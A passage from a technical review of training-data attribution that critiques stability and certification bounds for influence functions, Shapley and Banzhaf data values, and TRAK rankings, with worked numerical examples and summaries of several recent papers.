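The kernel also lacks a first-order term. Li and colleagues call it complete and put the remaining error at order ε², but their derivation omits the change in the Hessian as the parameters move. This term is zero for squared loss, whose curvature does not depend on the parameters, but it can dominate for logistic loss. In the example with 1,000 inputs and λ = 0.01, the kernel as they define it has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 14,400, and adding the missing term raises that limit to about 159,000. For one input moved by 0.01, the corresponding limits on the change in score are 0.14 and 1.59. These are worst-case figures,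 and the term may be much smaller on real data, but an interval that omits it is not guaranteed to contain the true score.

Even with the missing term restored, the interval would omit second-order terms, which can matter when the Hessian has a flat direction. If the smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.02 to 0.01, its inverse doubles from 50 to 100, but a first-order approximation gives only 75. Li and colleagues give no constant for the omitted terms, so a user cannot tell how small ε must be for them to be negligible.

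Estimating L_S introduces further error. The algorithm takes the largest value of |S(z) − S(z′)|/‖z − z′‖ over all pairs of training examples. The true constant is the largest ratio over all possible examples, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. For the function x² between 0 and 1, the true constant is 2, but if the only observed points are 0 and 1, the estimate is 1 and the interval is half as wide as it should be. An attacker can also move data to places where no training example lies. For logistic regression, deriving an upper limit on L_S from the formulas, as in the figures above, avoids this problem but usually gives a much wider interval.

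Deleting one of n examples moves the training distribution by at most D/n, where D is the greatest distance between any two examples. Li and colleagues therefore also claim that the interval contains the true leave-one-out effect if ε is at least D/n and second-order terms are negligible. They give no proof and don't test the intervals on a convex model.

A version of the claim does follow from convexity. As the weight on the deleted example falls gradually from 1/n to zero, the influence score for the current weights gives the rate at which the test loss changes. The total change, multiplied by −n to put it in the same units, is an average of these scores, up to a rescaling by a factor of at most n/(n − 1). Every intermediate distribution lies within D/n of the original, so the effect falls inside the exact range of influence scores, up to that rescaling. But the algorithm computes a first-order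 interval instead of the exact range, using an incomplete kernel and an estimated Lipschitz constant. The first-order approximation, the incomplete kernel and the estimated constant can each make the interval too narrow.

A safe interval may also be too wide to be useful. Inputs of length at most 1 can be up to 2 apart, so with 1,000 examples ε must be at least 0.002, even ignoring differences between labels. With the limit of 159,000 on L_S, the interval would extend 317 on either side of a score that cannot exceed 100. For deep networks, Li and colleagues abandon this construction and certify a different attribution score.

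### Accuracy against retraining

A stable influence score may still be a poor estimate of the effect of retraining without an example. A method that gave every example a score of zero would be perfectly stable. Influence functions can also be inaccurate because they use the Hessian of the full training set, which includes the example whose removal effect they are meant to predict.

A Newton step corrects this by computing the Hessian without the deleted example. It approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic function and moves straight to that function's minimum. For linear regression, whose loss is already quadratic, the result is exact. In linear and logistic regression, the corrected shift in the parameters is simply

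influence-function shift / (1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the curvature in its own direction the example supplies. At a leverage of 0.5, the influence function predicts only half of the corrected shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose multiplying each score by 1/(1 − h), which costs little because one Hessian inverse serves for all the examples.

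The correction can change the ranking of examples. If one example has a score of 2 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of 1.5 and a leverage of 0.5, the corrected scores are about 2.2 and 3. The corrected score can also be less stable. If an example's leverage rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the correction multiplies its score by 20 instead of 10. This sensitivity reflects a real dependence, because the effect of deleting such an example depends heavily on how much support the remaining data give in its direction.

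In the logistic example with λ = 0.01, no leverage exceeds 0.025, so the correction is at most about 3%. Yet the bound on the change in scores was comparable to a typical score. The estimate is much more accurate than one would expect from the stability bound, and one cannot infer a score's accuracy from its stability or the reverse.

The errors are much larger when the model has about as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regression on features from pretrained networks and on word counts, for tasks such as telling dogs from fish or spam from ordinary email. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, at random or in clusters, and refitted the model. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect on predictions and losses, while the rescaled scores closely matched it. On the dog-and-fish task, which had 1,800 images and 2,048 features,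 influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation. With 40,000 film reviews and 512 features, the two methods performed similarly, but influence functions became less accurate as the number of reviews fell.

In another test, they added a copy of a test image to the training set with the wrong label. Influence functions underestimated how much removing the copy would change the model's output on the test image. Anyone using uncorrected scores to look for harmful training data is therefore likely to underrate some of the examples that matter most.

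Older bounds were too loose to explain when influence functions would be accurate. The standard proof assumes a minimum curvature at every setting of the parameters and gives an error bound for a Newton step that is proportional to 1/λ³. For deleting one example from the logistic model above, the bound allows an error of up to 0.048 in the parameters, while a typical deletion in the ten-feature case moves them by only about 0.014. The bound also gets worse as the dataset grows if the penalty is chosen to best predict new data, because that penalty usually shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters.

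Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, replace the global assumption with local ones. They require the loss on the remaining examples to have curvature of at least μ within some distance r of the point where the Newton step ends, and the Hessian to change slowly along the step. The slow change limits the gradient at the end of the step to some length C. If C/μ is less than r, the curvature makes the loss increase with distance from that point between C/μ and r, so a minimum must lie within C/μ of it. For a convex model, that minimum is the retrained solution.

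They then work out the error for unregularised logistic regression on normally distributed inputs, when n is much larger than d². For one randomly chosen deletion, the average error of the Newton step scales as d/n², and the average gap between the Newton step and the influence function scales as d^(3/2)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The deletion moves the parameters by about √d/n, so the relative error of the influence function is about d/n, which is on the order of 0.0001 with 100 parameters and a million examples. The ratio d/n is also the average leverage in an unregularised model, so the theory is consistent with the simple correction.

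Influence functions also have a problem predicting the effect of deleting many examples at once, as when a contributor withdraws a whole catalogue. Adding up the individual scores ignores that each deletion matters more because the remaining dataset is smaller. For k deleted examples, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum of the rescaled scores by n/(n − k), which raises it by 11% if a tenth of the data is deleted. In their experiments on random deletions, this reduced the error to roughly that of a full Newton step.

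For a non-convex model, the theorem guarantees only that a minimum lies near the end of the Newton step if the local conditions hold, and retraining may find a different minimum. The bounds also limit the size of the parameter error but not its direction, which affects how much the error changes a particular test loss.

In deep networks, the Hessian is too large to invert, so every practical method approximates it and adds error. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) compared several approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. More faithful approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC, a method that splits each layer's curvature into two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its gradients. K-FAC gets many eigenvalues wrong, and since the score divides by them,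 an underestimated eigenvalue inflates the score, as a flat direction does in the stability bound.

Researchers can rarely retrain a language model once for every deleted example, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested groups of examples instead. They isolated the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, trained GPT-2-type models with and without them, and checked whether the models trained with them had learned something the others had not. They then tested whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the task, model size and Hessian approximation. The researchers also note that with the usual remedies for negative curvature, including damping, the score no longer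 estimates the leave-one-out effect.

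## Bounding the change in Shapley and Banzhaf values

Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages of differences in utility, with no inverse Hessian, so any bound on the change in utility also bounds the change in the values. The proofs are short, but the bounds are often too large to be useful. If 1,000 examples raise utility from 0 to 1, the average Shapley value is 0.001, so a data seller learns almost nothing from a guarantee that no value will change by more than 0.01.

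### Moving one example

Ghorbani and colleagues prove their limit for the distributional Shapley value. To define it, fix an example z, draw m − 1 other examples at random from a distribution, and compute z's Shapley value in the combined dataset. The distributional value ν(z) is the average result over all such draws. Any subset of a random sample is itself a random sample, so the definition simplifies to

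ν(z) = average of U(S with z) − U(S)

The average weights every size k from 1 to m equally and, for each k, runs over random sets S of k − 1 examples.

Suppose the utility is Lipschitz stable, meaning that replacing z with z′ in a training set of size k changes the utility by at most β(k) times the distance between z and z′.

1. Write ν(z) and ν(z′) as averages over the same random sets S.
2. Subtract one from the other. U(S) cancels, which leaves the average of U(S with z) − U(S with z′).
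3. Each of these differences is at most β(k) × distance, so

|ν(z) − ν(z′)| ≤ (average of β(k) for k = 1 to m) × distance

This bound shrinks to zero as the two examples become identical, whereas Jia and colleagues' bound for stable learners is the same for every pair.

If β(k) = 1/k and m = 1,000, the average of β(k) is about 0.0075, so moving an example by 0.1 changes its value by at most 0.00075. If the average value is 0.001, this limit is three-quarters of it. If training raises accuracy only from 50% to 90%, the average value is 0.0004 and the limit is nearly twice that.

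The guarantee becomes slightly weaker relative to the average value as the dataset grows, because the limit falls roughly as log(m)/m while the average falls as 1/m. With a million examples and a total utility of 1, the same edit could change a value by 1.4 times the average. To guarantee a change below 10% of the average, the edit must be smaller than about 0.013 with 1,000 examples and 0.007 with a million.

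Ghorbani and colleagues' example of a Lipschitz-stable learner is a regularised kernel method. A kernel method maps each input to a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and fits a linear model to those features. The distance between two examples with the same label is the distance between their features. For a convex loss and the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖² on the fitted function f, they give

β(k) = 2L²R/(λk)

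where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction, and R is the average length of the features of test inputs. With L = R = 1 and λ = 0.01, β(k) is 200/k, so the limit for an edit of 0.1 rises from 0.00075 to 0.15, or 150 times the average value.

Their proof omits the assumption that the slope of the loss changes gradually, and adding it raises this constant. In the logistic model of the previous section, if the parameters are limited only by the bound that the penalty guarantees, moving one training input changes its gradient by at most 3.9 times the distance moved. By the earlier argument, the parameters then move by at most 3.9/(0.01k), or about 390/k, times that distance. If utility is a constant minus the average test loss, β(k) is then about 390/k, roughly twice the published figure.

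For some kernels, this guarantee extends to changes in the raw input. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the distance between two inputs' features is at most the distance between the inputs divided by the kernel's width, which the engineer chooses. A deep network learns its features during training, so it has no such fixed bound.

### Fixed datasets and shifting distributions

Shapley values are usually computed on one particular dataset, and Ghorbani and colleagues warn that their stability results do not generally hold for these ordinary Shapley values. The warning applies to comparisons of a record's value across two different samples. The proof still works for edits to a single dataset, because Lipschitz stability holds for every set S, not just on average. If z changes to z′ and everything else stays the same, U(S) cancels as before and the bound is identical.

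The same reasoning covers two examples in one dataset. A formula that Wang and Jia use to compare scores implies, for Shapley values,

Shapley(i) − Shapley(j) = average, over k = 1 to n − 1, of the mean of U(S with i) − U(S with j)

where the mean runs over all sets S of k − 1 other examples. The two values therefore differ by at most the average of β(k) times the distance between i and j. Near-identical photographs with the same label must receive near-identical Shapley values, provided the utility is Lipschitz stable.

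An example's value also depends on the rest of the data. Ghorbani and colleagues bound this effect for two distributions separated by a Wasserstein distance W. Pair each example drawn from one distribution with an example drawn from the other, and swap them one at a time. Each swap can change both U(S with z) and U(S), so it changes z's contribution by at most 2β(k) × distance, where k is the size of S. There are k swaps for a set of that size. Averaging over the sizes and choosing the best pairing gives

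|change in ν(z)| ≤ (2/m) × (sum of kβ(k) for k = 1 to m − 1) × W

If β(k) = 1/k, every term in the sum equals 1 and the bound is about 2W for any dataset size. Since the average value is about 1/m, the bound is uninformative unless W is below roughly 1/m. With 1,000 examples and W = 0.01, the bound allows a value to change by about 0.02, which is 20 times the average.

This bound also holds for a fixed dataset if W is replaced by the average distance that the other examples move. If one of the other 999 examples moves by 0.1, the average is 0.0001 and z's value changes by at most 0.0002. Small errors in every record could have a larger effect. If measurement error moves each record by 0.001, an example's own error can change its value by at most 0.0000075, but the errors in the other records could change it by up to 0.002, twice the average value.

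The true effect can be much smaller than the theorem's bound. In the earlier task of estimating a distribution's mean, if all the data lie within a distance of 1 from the true mean, then β(k) is 2/k and the theorem allows a shift of 0.01 to change a value by 0.04. For 1,000 examples, a direct calculation shows that shifting all the other data by 0.01 in the same direction changes the value by at most about 0.00012, less than 1/300 of the bound. The bound is loose here because the proof adds the sizes of the changes in U(S with z) and U(S), although the changes nearly cancel in this task. A better general bound would need a condition on how much the effect of adding z depends on the other data, which Lipschitz stability does not provide.

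The theorem also assumes that the utility is fixed. If a buyer measures performance on the shifted distribution, the utility of every subset can change by a further LW, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the test example. This can increase the change in any Shapley value by at most 2LW.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how well distributional values transfer between datasets. A simulated broker estimated the values of records for sale without seeing the buyers' data. Each buyer held 100 or 500 examples, bought the same number, and computed ordinary Shapley values on the combined data. Across four datasets, the broker's and buyers' rankings of the records generally agreed well, though in some cases the rank correlation was only about 0.6. Even then, the broker and the buyers had similar estimates of the purchase's total value. A broker could therefore price a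 whole set with more confidence than each record in it.

Estimating the values from random subsets also introduces error. Suppose a broker wants every value for 1,000 examples to be accurate to within 0.0001, a tenth of the average value, with 95% confidence. Without any stability assumption, Ghorbani and colleagues' bound requires about 2 billion random subsets. If adding an example to k − 1 others never changes utility by more than 1/k, additions to large subsets can have only small effects, so the broker can sample small subsets more often and needs only about 120,000 subsets in total.

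### Where utility jumps

Accuracy is not Lipschitz stable. Suppose a validation image lies almost exactly on a classifier's decision boundary. A tiny edit to a training image can then move the boundary to the other side of the validation image, which changes accuracy by 0.001 if there are 1,000 validation images. If the edit has size 0.000001, β(k) must be at least 1,000. If an edit half as large has the same effect, β(k) must be at least 2,000, and this lower bound grows without limit as the edit needed gets smaller.

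Shapley values based on accuracy can still vary smoothly in practice, because they average over many subsets and a small edit crosses the boundary in only a few of them. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on this smoothness to value 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, estimated values for 1,000 images and used regression to predict the rest. Removing the half of the images with the highest predicted values reduced accuracy from 77% to 68%. The predictions were therefore informative overall, but the experiment did not measure how much editing an image changes its score.

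In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the jumps are easy to calculate. In the original version of nearest-neighbour Shapley, the utility of S for one validation input is the number of correct labels among its K nearest examples in S, divided by K. Suppose K = 1, the nearest training example has the right label and the second nearest has the wrong one. If the validation input moves enough to swap their order, each example's value falls by 0.5, however small the move. The two values fall by 1 in total because the prediction based on all the data changes from right to wrong. When values are averaged over 1,000 validation inputs, this swap lowers each example's value by 0.0005, which is half of a typical value of 0.001.

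A larger K makes these jumps smaller. With K = 5, swapping the two nearest examples changes nothing, because both still vote. If the fifth nearest has the right label and the sixth the wrong one, swapping them lowers the value of each of the six nearest examples by 1/30.

### Noise in the validation set

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, tested the combined effect of many such swaps. They kept the training data fixed, added Gaussian noise to the features of the validation examples and recomputed the Shapley values with soft-label nearest-neighbour classifiers, using K = 5 in the experiments on real data. On synthetic two-dimensional data with two overlapping classes, the values moved towards zero as the noise increased. Their average and spread fell, and fewer training examples had positive values. The same pattern appeared in a dataset on credit-card default.

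To find the cause, Shen and colleagues looked at validation examples one at a time. Noise shrank the values computed from examples near the boundary between the classes until most were close to zero. For examples well inside a class, noise changed which training examples were their neighbours, but the values kept their signs and their range narrowed only a little.

With two validation examples from different classes, noise also changed the signs of some values. The number of training examples with positive values fell by around 700 when neither validation example lay near the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 in the arrangements where one or both did. Shen and colleagues conclude that validation examples near the boundary mainly reduce the spread, while those farther away account for most of the loss of positive values.

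The average Shapley value falls partly because the values add up to the gain in utility over an untrained model, and that gain shrinks when noise makes the validation inputs harder to classify. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and guessing gives 50%, the total falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the average falls by a third. If all the values shrank by the same factor, a market that divides a fixed payment in proportion to them would pay each provider the same amount as before. Payments change only if some providers' values fall by a larger proportion than others', and the average, spread and number of positive values do not show whether this happens.

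Shen and colleagues also propose a correction that splits the validation set into boundary and non-boundary examples according to how mixed the labels of their five nearest neighbours are. It then rescales each group's scores to match the spread of the noise-free scores, and adds a constant that restores the original share of positive values. On the synthetic data and six real datasets, the corrected values closely matched the originals in spread and in the number of positives. But the correction sets the share of positive values directly and nearly sets the spread, so the match does not show that it recovered each example's original value. The method also needs noise-free scores as a target, which a buyer with only noisy validation data would not have.

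### Noise in the utility

Wang and Jia compare how different semivalues respond to errors in the measured utility, such as those caused by random seeds. A semivalue averages U(S with i) − U(S) over subsets S, with weights that depend only on their size. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all semivalues.

Treat the utilities of all 2ⁿ subsets as one long vector, and the n scores as a shorter one. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any semivalue:

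length of the change in scores ≤ (length of the change in utilities) / 2^(n/2 − 1)

Suppose the measured utility of every subset is wrong by at most τ. The vector of errors then has length at most τ × 2^(n/2). Dividing by 2^(n/2 − 1) shows that the whole vector of Banzhaf values changes by at most 2τ, however many examples there are.

That movement can all fall on a single example. If utility is τ too high whenever the subset contains example i and τ too low otherwise, i's Banzhaf value rises by 2τ and no other value changes. For τ = 0.01, the rise is 0.02, again far above a typical value for 1,000 examples. But errors of this size cannot move all the values that far at once, because the root-mean-square change over 1,000 values is at most 2τ/√1,000, or about 0.0006.

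The Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value depends on how one measures error. An error of τ on the subset containing only example i changes i's Shapley value by τ/n and its Banzhaf value by τ/2ⁿ⁻¹. When every subset may be wrong by up to τ, this advantage nearly disappears. With 1,000 examples, the vector of Shapley values then moves by at most about 3.1τ. The vector of leave-one-out scores can move by about 63τ, because every score can change by 2τ at once.

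Lipschitz constants are also awkward for comparing semivalues, because semivalues come on different scales. Wang and Jia therefore prefer a measure based on rankings. They say the utility distinguishes i from j by a gap g if, at every subset size, adding i gives at least g more utility on average than adding j. The safety margin is the length of the shortest vector of utility errors that can reverse the order of such a pair.

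| | Safety margin, 10 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | g | g |
| Shapley | 5.8g | 706g |
| Banzhaf | 16g | about 10¹⁵⁰ × g |

No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. An attacker trying to reverse a ranking does best to corrupt the subsets with the most weight, but the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so no subset is an especially good target. A few other semivalues reach the same margin by weighting odd and even subset sizes differently, which Wang and Jia see no natural reason to do.

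The enormous margin for 1,000 examples gives less protection than its size suggests, because small errors on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets add up to a very long error vector. If the error has the same size on every subset, the Banzhaf ranking is safe as long as that size is below g/2. The Shapley and leave-one-out rankings are then safe too, since each comparison between i and j changes by less than g. The Banzhaf value's extra protection is against errors that are large on some subsets and small on most, such as those from a few failed training runs.

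The gap g is also tiny for similar examples. If β(k) = 1/k and two of 1,000 examples are 0.1 apart, g cannot exceed about 0.0001, so the guarantee requires every utility to be accurate to within 0.00005. Even on a validation set of 10,000 images, accuracy changes in steps of 0.0001.

Independent random errors partly cancel. If each subset's utility has independent noise with standard deviation σ and there are 10 examples, the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1.41σ for leave-one-out, 0.22σ for Shapley and 0.06σ for Banzhaf.

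With large datasets, the estimation method matters as much as the definition of the score. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Banzhaf rankings agreed far better across random seeds than Shapley rankings did. Wang and Jia valued 2,000 images and trained on 50,000 sampled subsets for each score. The Shapley estimator adds images one at a time in a random order, so 50,000 subsets provide only 25 orders. Each Shapley value therefore averages 25 noisy differences, which leaves noise of about 0.28σ.

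For Banzhaf values they used a more efficient estimator:

estimated Banzhaf(i) = average utility of sampled subsets with i − average utility of those without i

Every trained model contributes to every image's score, which reduces the noise to about 0.009σ, about 30 times less. Wang and Jia show that no other established semivalue allows an estimator of this form. Exact Shapley values would have noise of about 0.001σ, but computing them would require training on all 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Much of the difference in consistency therefore probably comes from the estimators, and Wang and Jia note that their results depend on the choice of estimator.

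They also varied the amount of noise by changing how many training runs they averaged for each subset. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and a separate dataset of 200 examples, and took the ranking from 50 repetitions as the reference. Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, by a margin that grew as the number of repetitions fell.

A more stable ranking is not always more useful. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets, then flagged the lowest-scoring 10% as suspect. On CIFAR-10, about 22% of the images flagged by Banzhaf values were mislabelled, compared with 15% for Shapley values and the 10% expected by chance. Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values on eight datasets, tied on one and did worse on four, sometimes by a wide margin. On a fraud-detection dataset, Banzhaf values scored 0.47 and Shapley values scored 0.65.

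### Changing the measure of performance

Utility also changes when an engineer picks a different measure of performance. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) computed values separately from two reasonable measures for a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. They compared the two rankings using Kendall correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

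| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the Credit dataset, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of nearly three-quarters of all pairs under the Shapley value, but only about 6% under the Banzhaf value. These differences are much larger than the standard errors across repeated estimates, which were at most 0.04. The Banzhaf ranking was more consistent than the Shapley ranking on seven of the eight datasets and less consistent on Pol.

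The formulas for the two measures suggest why. Let p be the share of validation examples that are truly positive, a the share that are positive and that the model labels positive, and b the share that it labels positive, rightly or wrongly. Then

accuracy = 1 − p + 2a − b

F1 = 2a/(p + b)

For a nearly perfect classifier, a and b are both close to p. Small changes in a and b affect F1 and accuracy in the same proportions, so the two measures rank training examples alike. For a classifier that labels almost nothing positive, F1 depends almost entirely on a, while accuracy still depends on b. Shapley values give a lot of weight to very small training sets, which tend to produce poor classifiers, while Banzhaf values mostly reflect sets about half the size of the full training set. This probably explains some of the difference between the columns, though not the result on Pol.

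Tamine and colleagues also consider utilities that mix two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness when fine-tuning a language model. Every semivalue is linear in the utility, so if helpfulness has weight v, an example's score is

v × (its helpfulness score) + (1 − v) × (its harmlessness score)

They plot each training example as a point with these two scores as its coordinates. The choice of v sets a direction in the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. If one example has scores of 0.003 for helpfulness and 0.001 for harmlessness, and another has 0.001 and 0.002, they swap places at v = 1/3. Once an engineer has computed both sets of scores, they can find, without further training, every weight at which two examples swap.

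## Certifying rankings for deep networks

Someone who discards the lowest-scoring examples, or reads only the top five, needs a guarantee about the order of the scores. A bound on the scores can provide one. Suppose a perturbation of size ε can move one example's score by at most εL₁ and another's by at most εL₂. In the worst case the higher score falls as far as it can while the lower one rises as far as it can, so the two examples keep their order if

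score gap > ε(L₁ + L₂)

If two scores are 3 and 2 and their Lipschitz constants are 20 and 30, no perturbation smaller than 0.02 can reverse their order. This is a certificate, a proved statement that a result cannot change under any perturbation up to a stated size.

The rule is often stricter than necessary because it assumes that the two scores move in opposite directions. An error in the full model's accuracy, for instance, moves all leave-one-out scores together and cannot reorder them. Replacing L₁ + L₂ with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores accounts for such shared changes. That constant is never larger than L₁ + L₂ and can be far smaller for two similar examples.

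The share of certified pairs in a ranking does not show whether its top entries are certified. With 1,000 examples there are 499,500 pairs, but membership in the top five depends only on the 4,975 pairs that compare one of the five with one of the other 995. A method could therefore certify 99% of all pairs without certifying that any of the five belongs in the top five.

### TRAK

To apply the rule to a deep network, we need a score whose sensitivity we can bound. Influence functions are a poor choice because retraining may end at a different minimum. For this reason, Li and colleagues certify TRAK, which uses a network that has already been trained. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, designed the method to approximate the network by a logistic regression, in five steps:

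1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. The gradient of the output then plays the role of the input to a linear model.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This gives a much shorter feature vector φ and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply the Newton step for logistic regression to these feature vectors. Park and colleagues leave out the leverage correction, which made little difference in their experiments, and multiply each training example's score by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
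4. Average over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, which smooths out differences between random seeds.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

Li and colleagues keep only the central part of step 3, for a single network:

TRAK(test, train) = φ(test)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(train)

Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training examples, plus a damping constant λ on the diagonal. Each eigenvalue of Q is the average squared component of the training features φ along the corresponding eigenvector, plus λ.

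The parts they omit can change the order. Suppose two examples have values of 3 and 2 from this formula, and the network gives their correct labels probabilities p of 0.95 and 0.60. Multiplying by 1 − p turns the values into 0.15 and 0.80, which reverses the order. Li and colleagues' implementation largely avoids this problem by using gradients of the loss, which already contain the factor 1 − p. Their certificate has no equivalent of step 4, so it does not cover a network trained with another seed. Step 5 can create ties but cannot reverse an order.

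The bound is possible because the network is fixed, so the certificate covers only the effect of the data on Q. Retraining the network on changed data would also change every feature vector, and the certificate does not cover that effect.

### Small eigenvalues

The score divides by the eigenvalues of Q, so it is most sensitive in directions where the training features hardly vary. Take a network with two features and

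Q = diag(1, 0.0001)

Let the test and training examples both have the feature vector (1, 0.01). The score is 1 × 1/1 + 0.01 × 0.01/0.0001 = 2. Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate of the training vector raises the score to 2.01. Adding 0.01 to the second coordinate raises it to 3, a change 100 times as large. A Lipschitz constant based on Euclidean distance must bound the change in the worse direction, so it is about 100 here.

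Li and colleagues found a similar spread in a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10. The condition number of Q, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, was 2.71 × 10⁵. They report that the smallest eigenvalue amplifies the Euclidean Lipschitz constant by a factor of 10,000. That factor equals 1/λ, where λ = 0.0001 is the damping constant they chose, so it partly reflects their own setting. With λ = 0.01, the factor could not have exceeded 100. But λ also affects how accurate the scores are, so an engineer cannot set it for stability alone. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* plots that accuracy against λ for models ranging from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, and proposes a way to choose λ without retraining.

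Some of the amplification applies only to changes that cannot happen. The classifier's last layer combines 512 image features and a constant into scores for ten classes, which takes 5,130 parameters. Adding the same 513 numbers to the parameters of every class leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient therefore has no component in 513 of the 5,130 directions for any image. The eigenvalue of Q in those directions is exactly λ, but no edit to an image can move its gradient along them. A Euclidean bound that uses the smallest eigenvalue still allows for such moves. Directions in which the gradient varies slightly are a real risk, as in the two-feature example.

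### Rescaling the distance

Li and colleagues' solution, Natural W-TRAK, changes how we measure a perturbation. The natural distance between two examples is

√((φ − φ′)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ − φ′))

In the two-feature example, this divides any move along the second coordinate by √0.0001, or 0.01. The move that raised the score to 3 now has length 1, while the move that raised it to 2.01 still has length 0.01. In both cases the score rises by the length of the move, so the constant is no longer inflated by one very sensitive direction.

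The authors justify this distance by arguing that it matches the score. TRAK gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little, while Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. If the training images hardly differ in some feature, shifting that feature by 0.01 can take an image well outside the training data, so it is reasonable to call that a large change.

Another argument concerns the units of the features. If the second feature of every example is multiplied by 100, the two vectors become (1, 1), Q becomes the identity matrix and the score is still 2. Natural distances also stay the same, apart from the effect of damping, but Euclidean distances change. It would be odd for a guarantee about an unchanged score to depend on the choice of units.

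But rescaling the distance does not make the score more stable. Adding 0.01 to the second coordinate still raises the score from 2 to 3. A certificate with a natural radius of 0.01 covers moves of up to 0.01 in the first coordinate but only 0.0001 in the second. Covering moves of up to 0.01 in every direction requires a natural radius of 1, which guarantees a change in score of at most √2, or about 1.41. The Euclidean calculation gives a tighter limit of 1.00 for the same moves.

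The same conversion works for the CIFAR-10 constants, which were 7.71 × 10⁷ for Euclidean distance and 1.01 × 10⁶ for natural distance. With a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0001, a feature change can be up to 100 times as long in natural distance as in Euclidean distance. Covering every feature change of a given Euclidean length therefore raises the natural-distance constant to 1.01 × 10⁸, slightly worse than the Euclidean one, so the 76-fold improvement comes from certifying a different set of perturbations.

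This conversion also limits the improvement. If both constants are exact, the Euclidean one is at most 100 times the natural one. Li and colleagues predict a ratio of about 500, the square root of the condition number, but this leaves out the largest eigenvalue, about 27. Dividing by its square root lowers the prediction to 100. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 images, they report a ratio of 3,015. With the damping they state, that is possible only if their Euclidean constant was at least 30 times larger than necessary.

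### The self-influence bound

To calculate the natural Lipschitz constant, Li and colleagues use each example's self-influence, its TRAK score on itself:

SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

This is n times the example's leverage, because Q is an average over n examples. It is also the squared length of the feature vector in natural units. Write ψ for a feature vector in those units, so that the TRAK score is simply the dot product of ψ(test) and ψ(train). The bound then takes three steps:

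1. Shifting a small share m of the training weight onto an example z changes Q. To first order, the part of the resulting change in score that depends on z is −m times the product of two numbers, ψ(test)·ψ(z) and ψ(train)·ψ(z).
2. If z moves by a natural distance d, the first of these numbers changes by at most √SI(test) × d and the second by at most √SI(train) × d.
3. Let R be the length of the longest ψ in the training set. As long as z stays within that length, the product changes by at most 2 × √SI(test) × √SI(train) × R × d.

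The Lipschitz constant is therefore

L = 2 × √SI(test) × √SI(train) × R

and the certified interval is the TRAK score ± εL. Here ε is a Wasserstein distance computed from natural distances. As in Wasserstein-Robust Influence Functions, the interval is accurate only to first order.

Like influence functions, the first-order estimate using Q⁻¹ understates the effect of deleting an example by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. As shown below, the constant of 1.01 × 10⁶ implies that at least one of the 50,000 images has a leverage of 0.10 or more. Deleting that image would have an effect at least 11% larger than the estimate.

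Li and colleagues prove the bound in two ways, which cover different perturbations. In the main text they move the scored example and keep Q fixed, while in the longer appendix proof, summarised above, they change Q and keep the scored example fixed. Neither proof combines the two effects, which differ greatly in size. Under a Wasserstein radius of ε, one of 50,000 examples can move by 50,000ε if nothing else moves. If that is the scored example, its score can change by √SI(test) × 50,000ε. With R = 71, the lowest value consistent with the reported constant, this change is at least about five times the half-width of the interval.

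### What the certificate covers on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues report that Natural W-TRAK certified 68.7% of ranking pairs, while the Euclidean version certified none. They say these are, to their knowledge, the first informative certified bounds for attribution in neural networks. If every uncertified pair swapped, the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings would be 0.687 − 0.313, or about 0.37. This guarantee is substantial if ε is large enough to cover realistic changes.

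They plot the certified share against ε, but neither their text nor their table gives the ε at which it is 68.7%. The percentage means little without that value, because under either distance every pair with different scores becomes certifiable as ε approaches zero.

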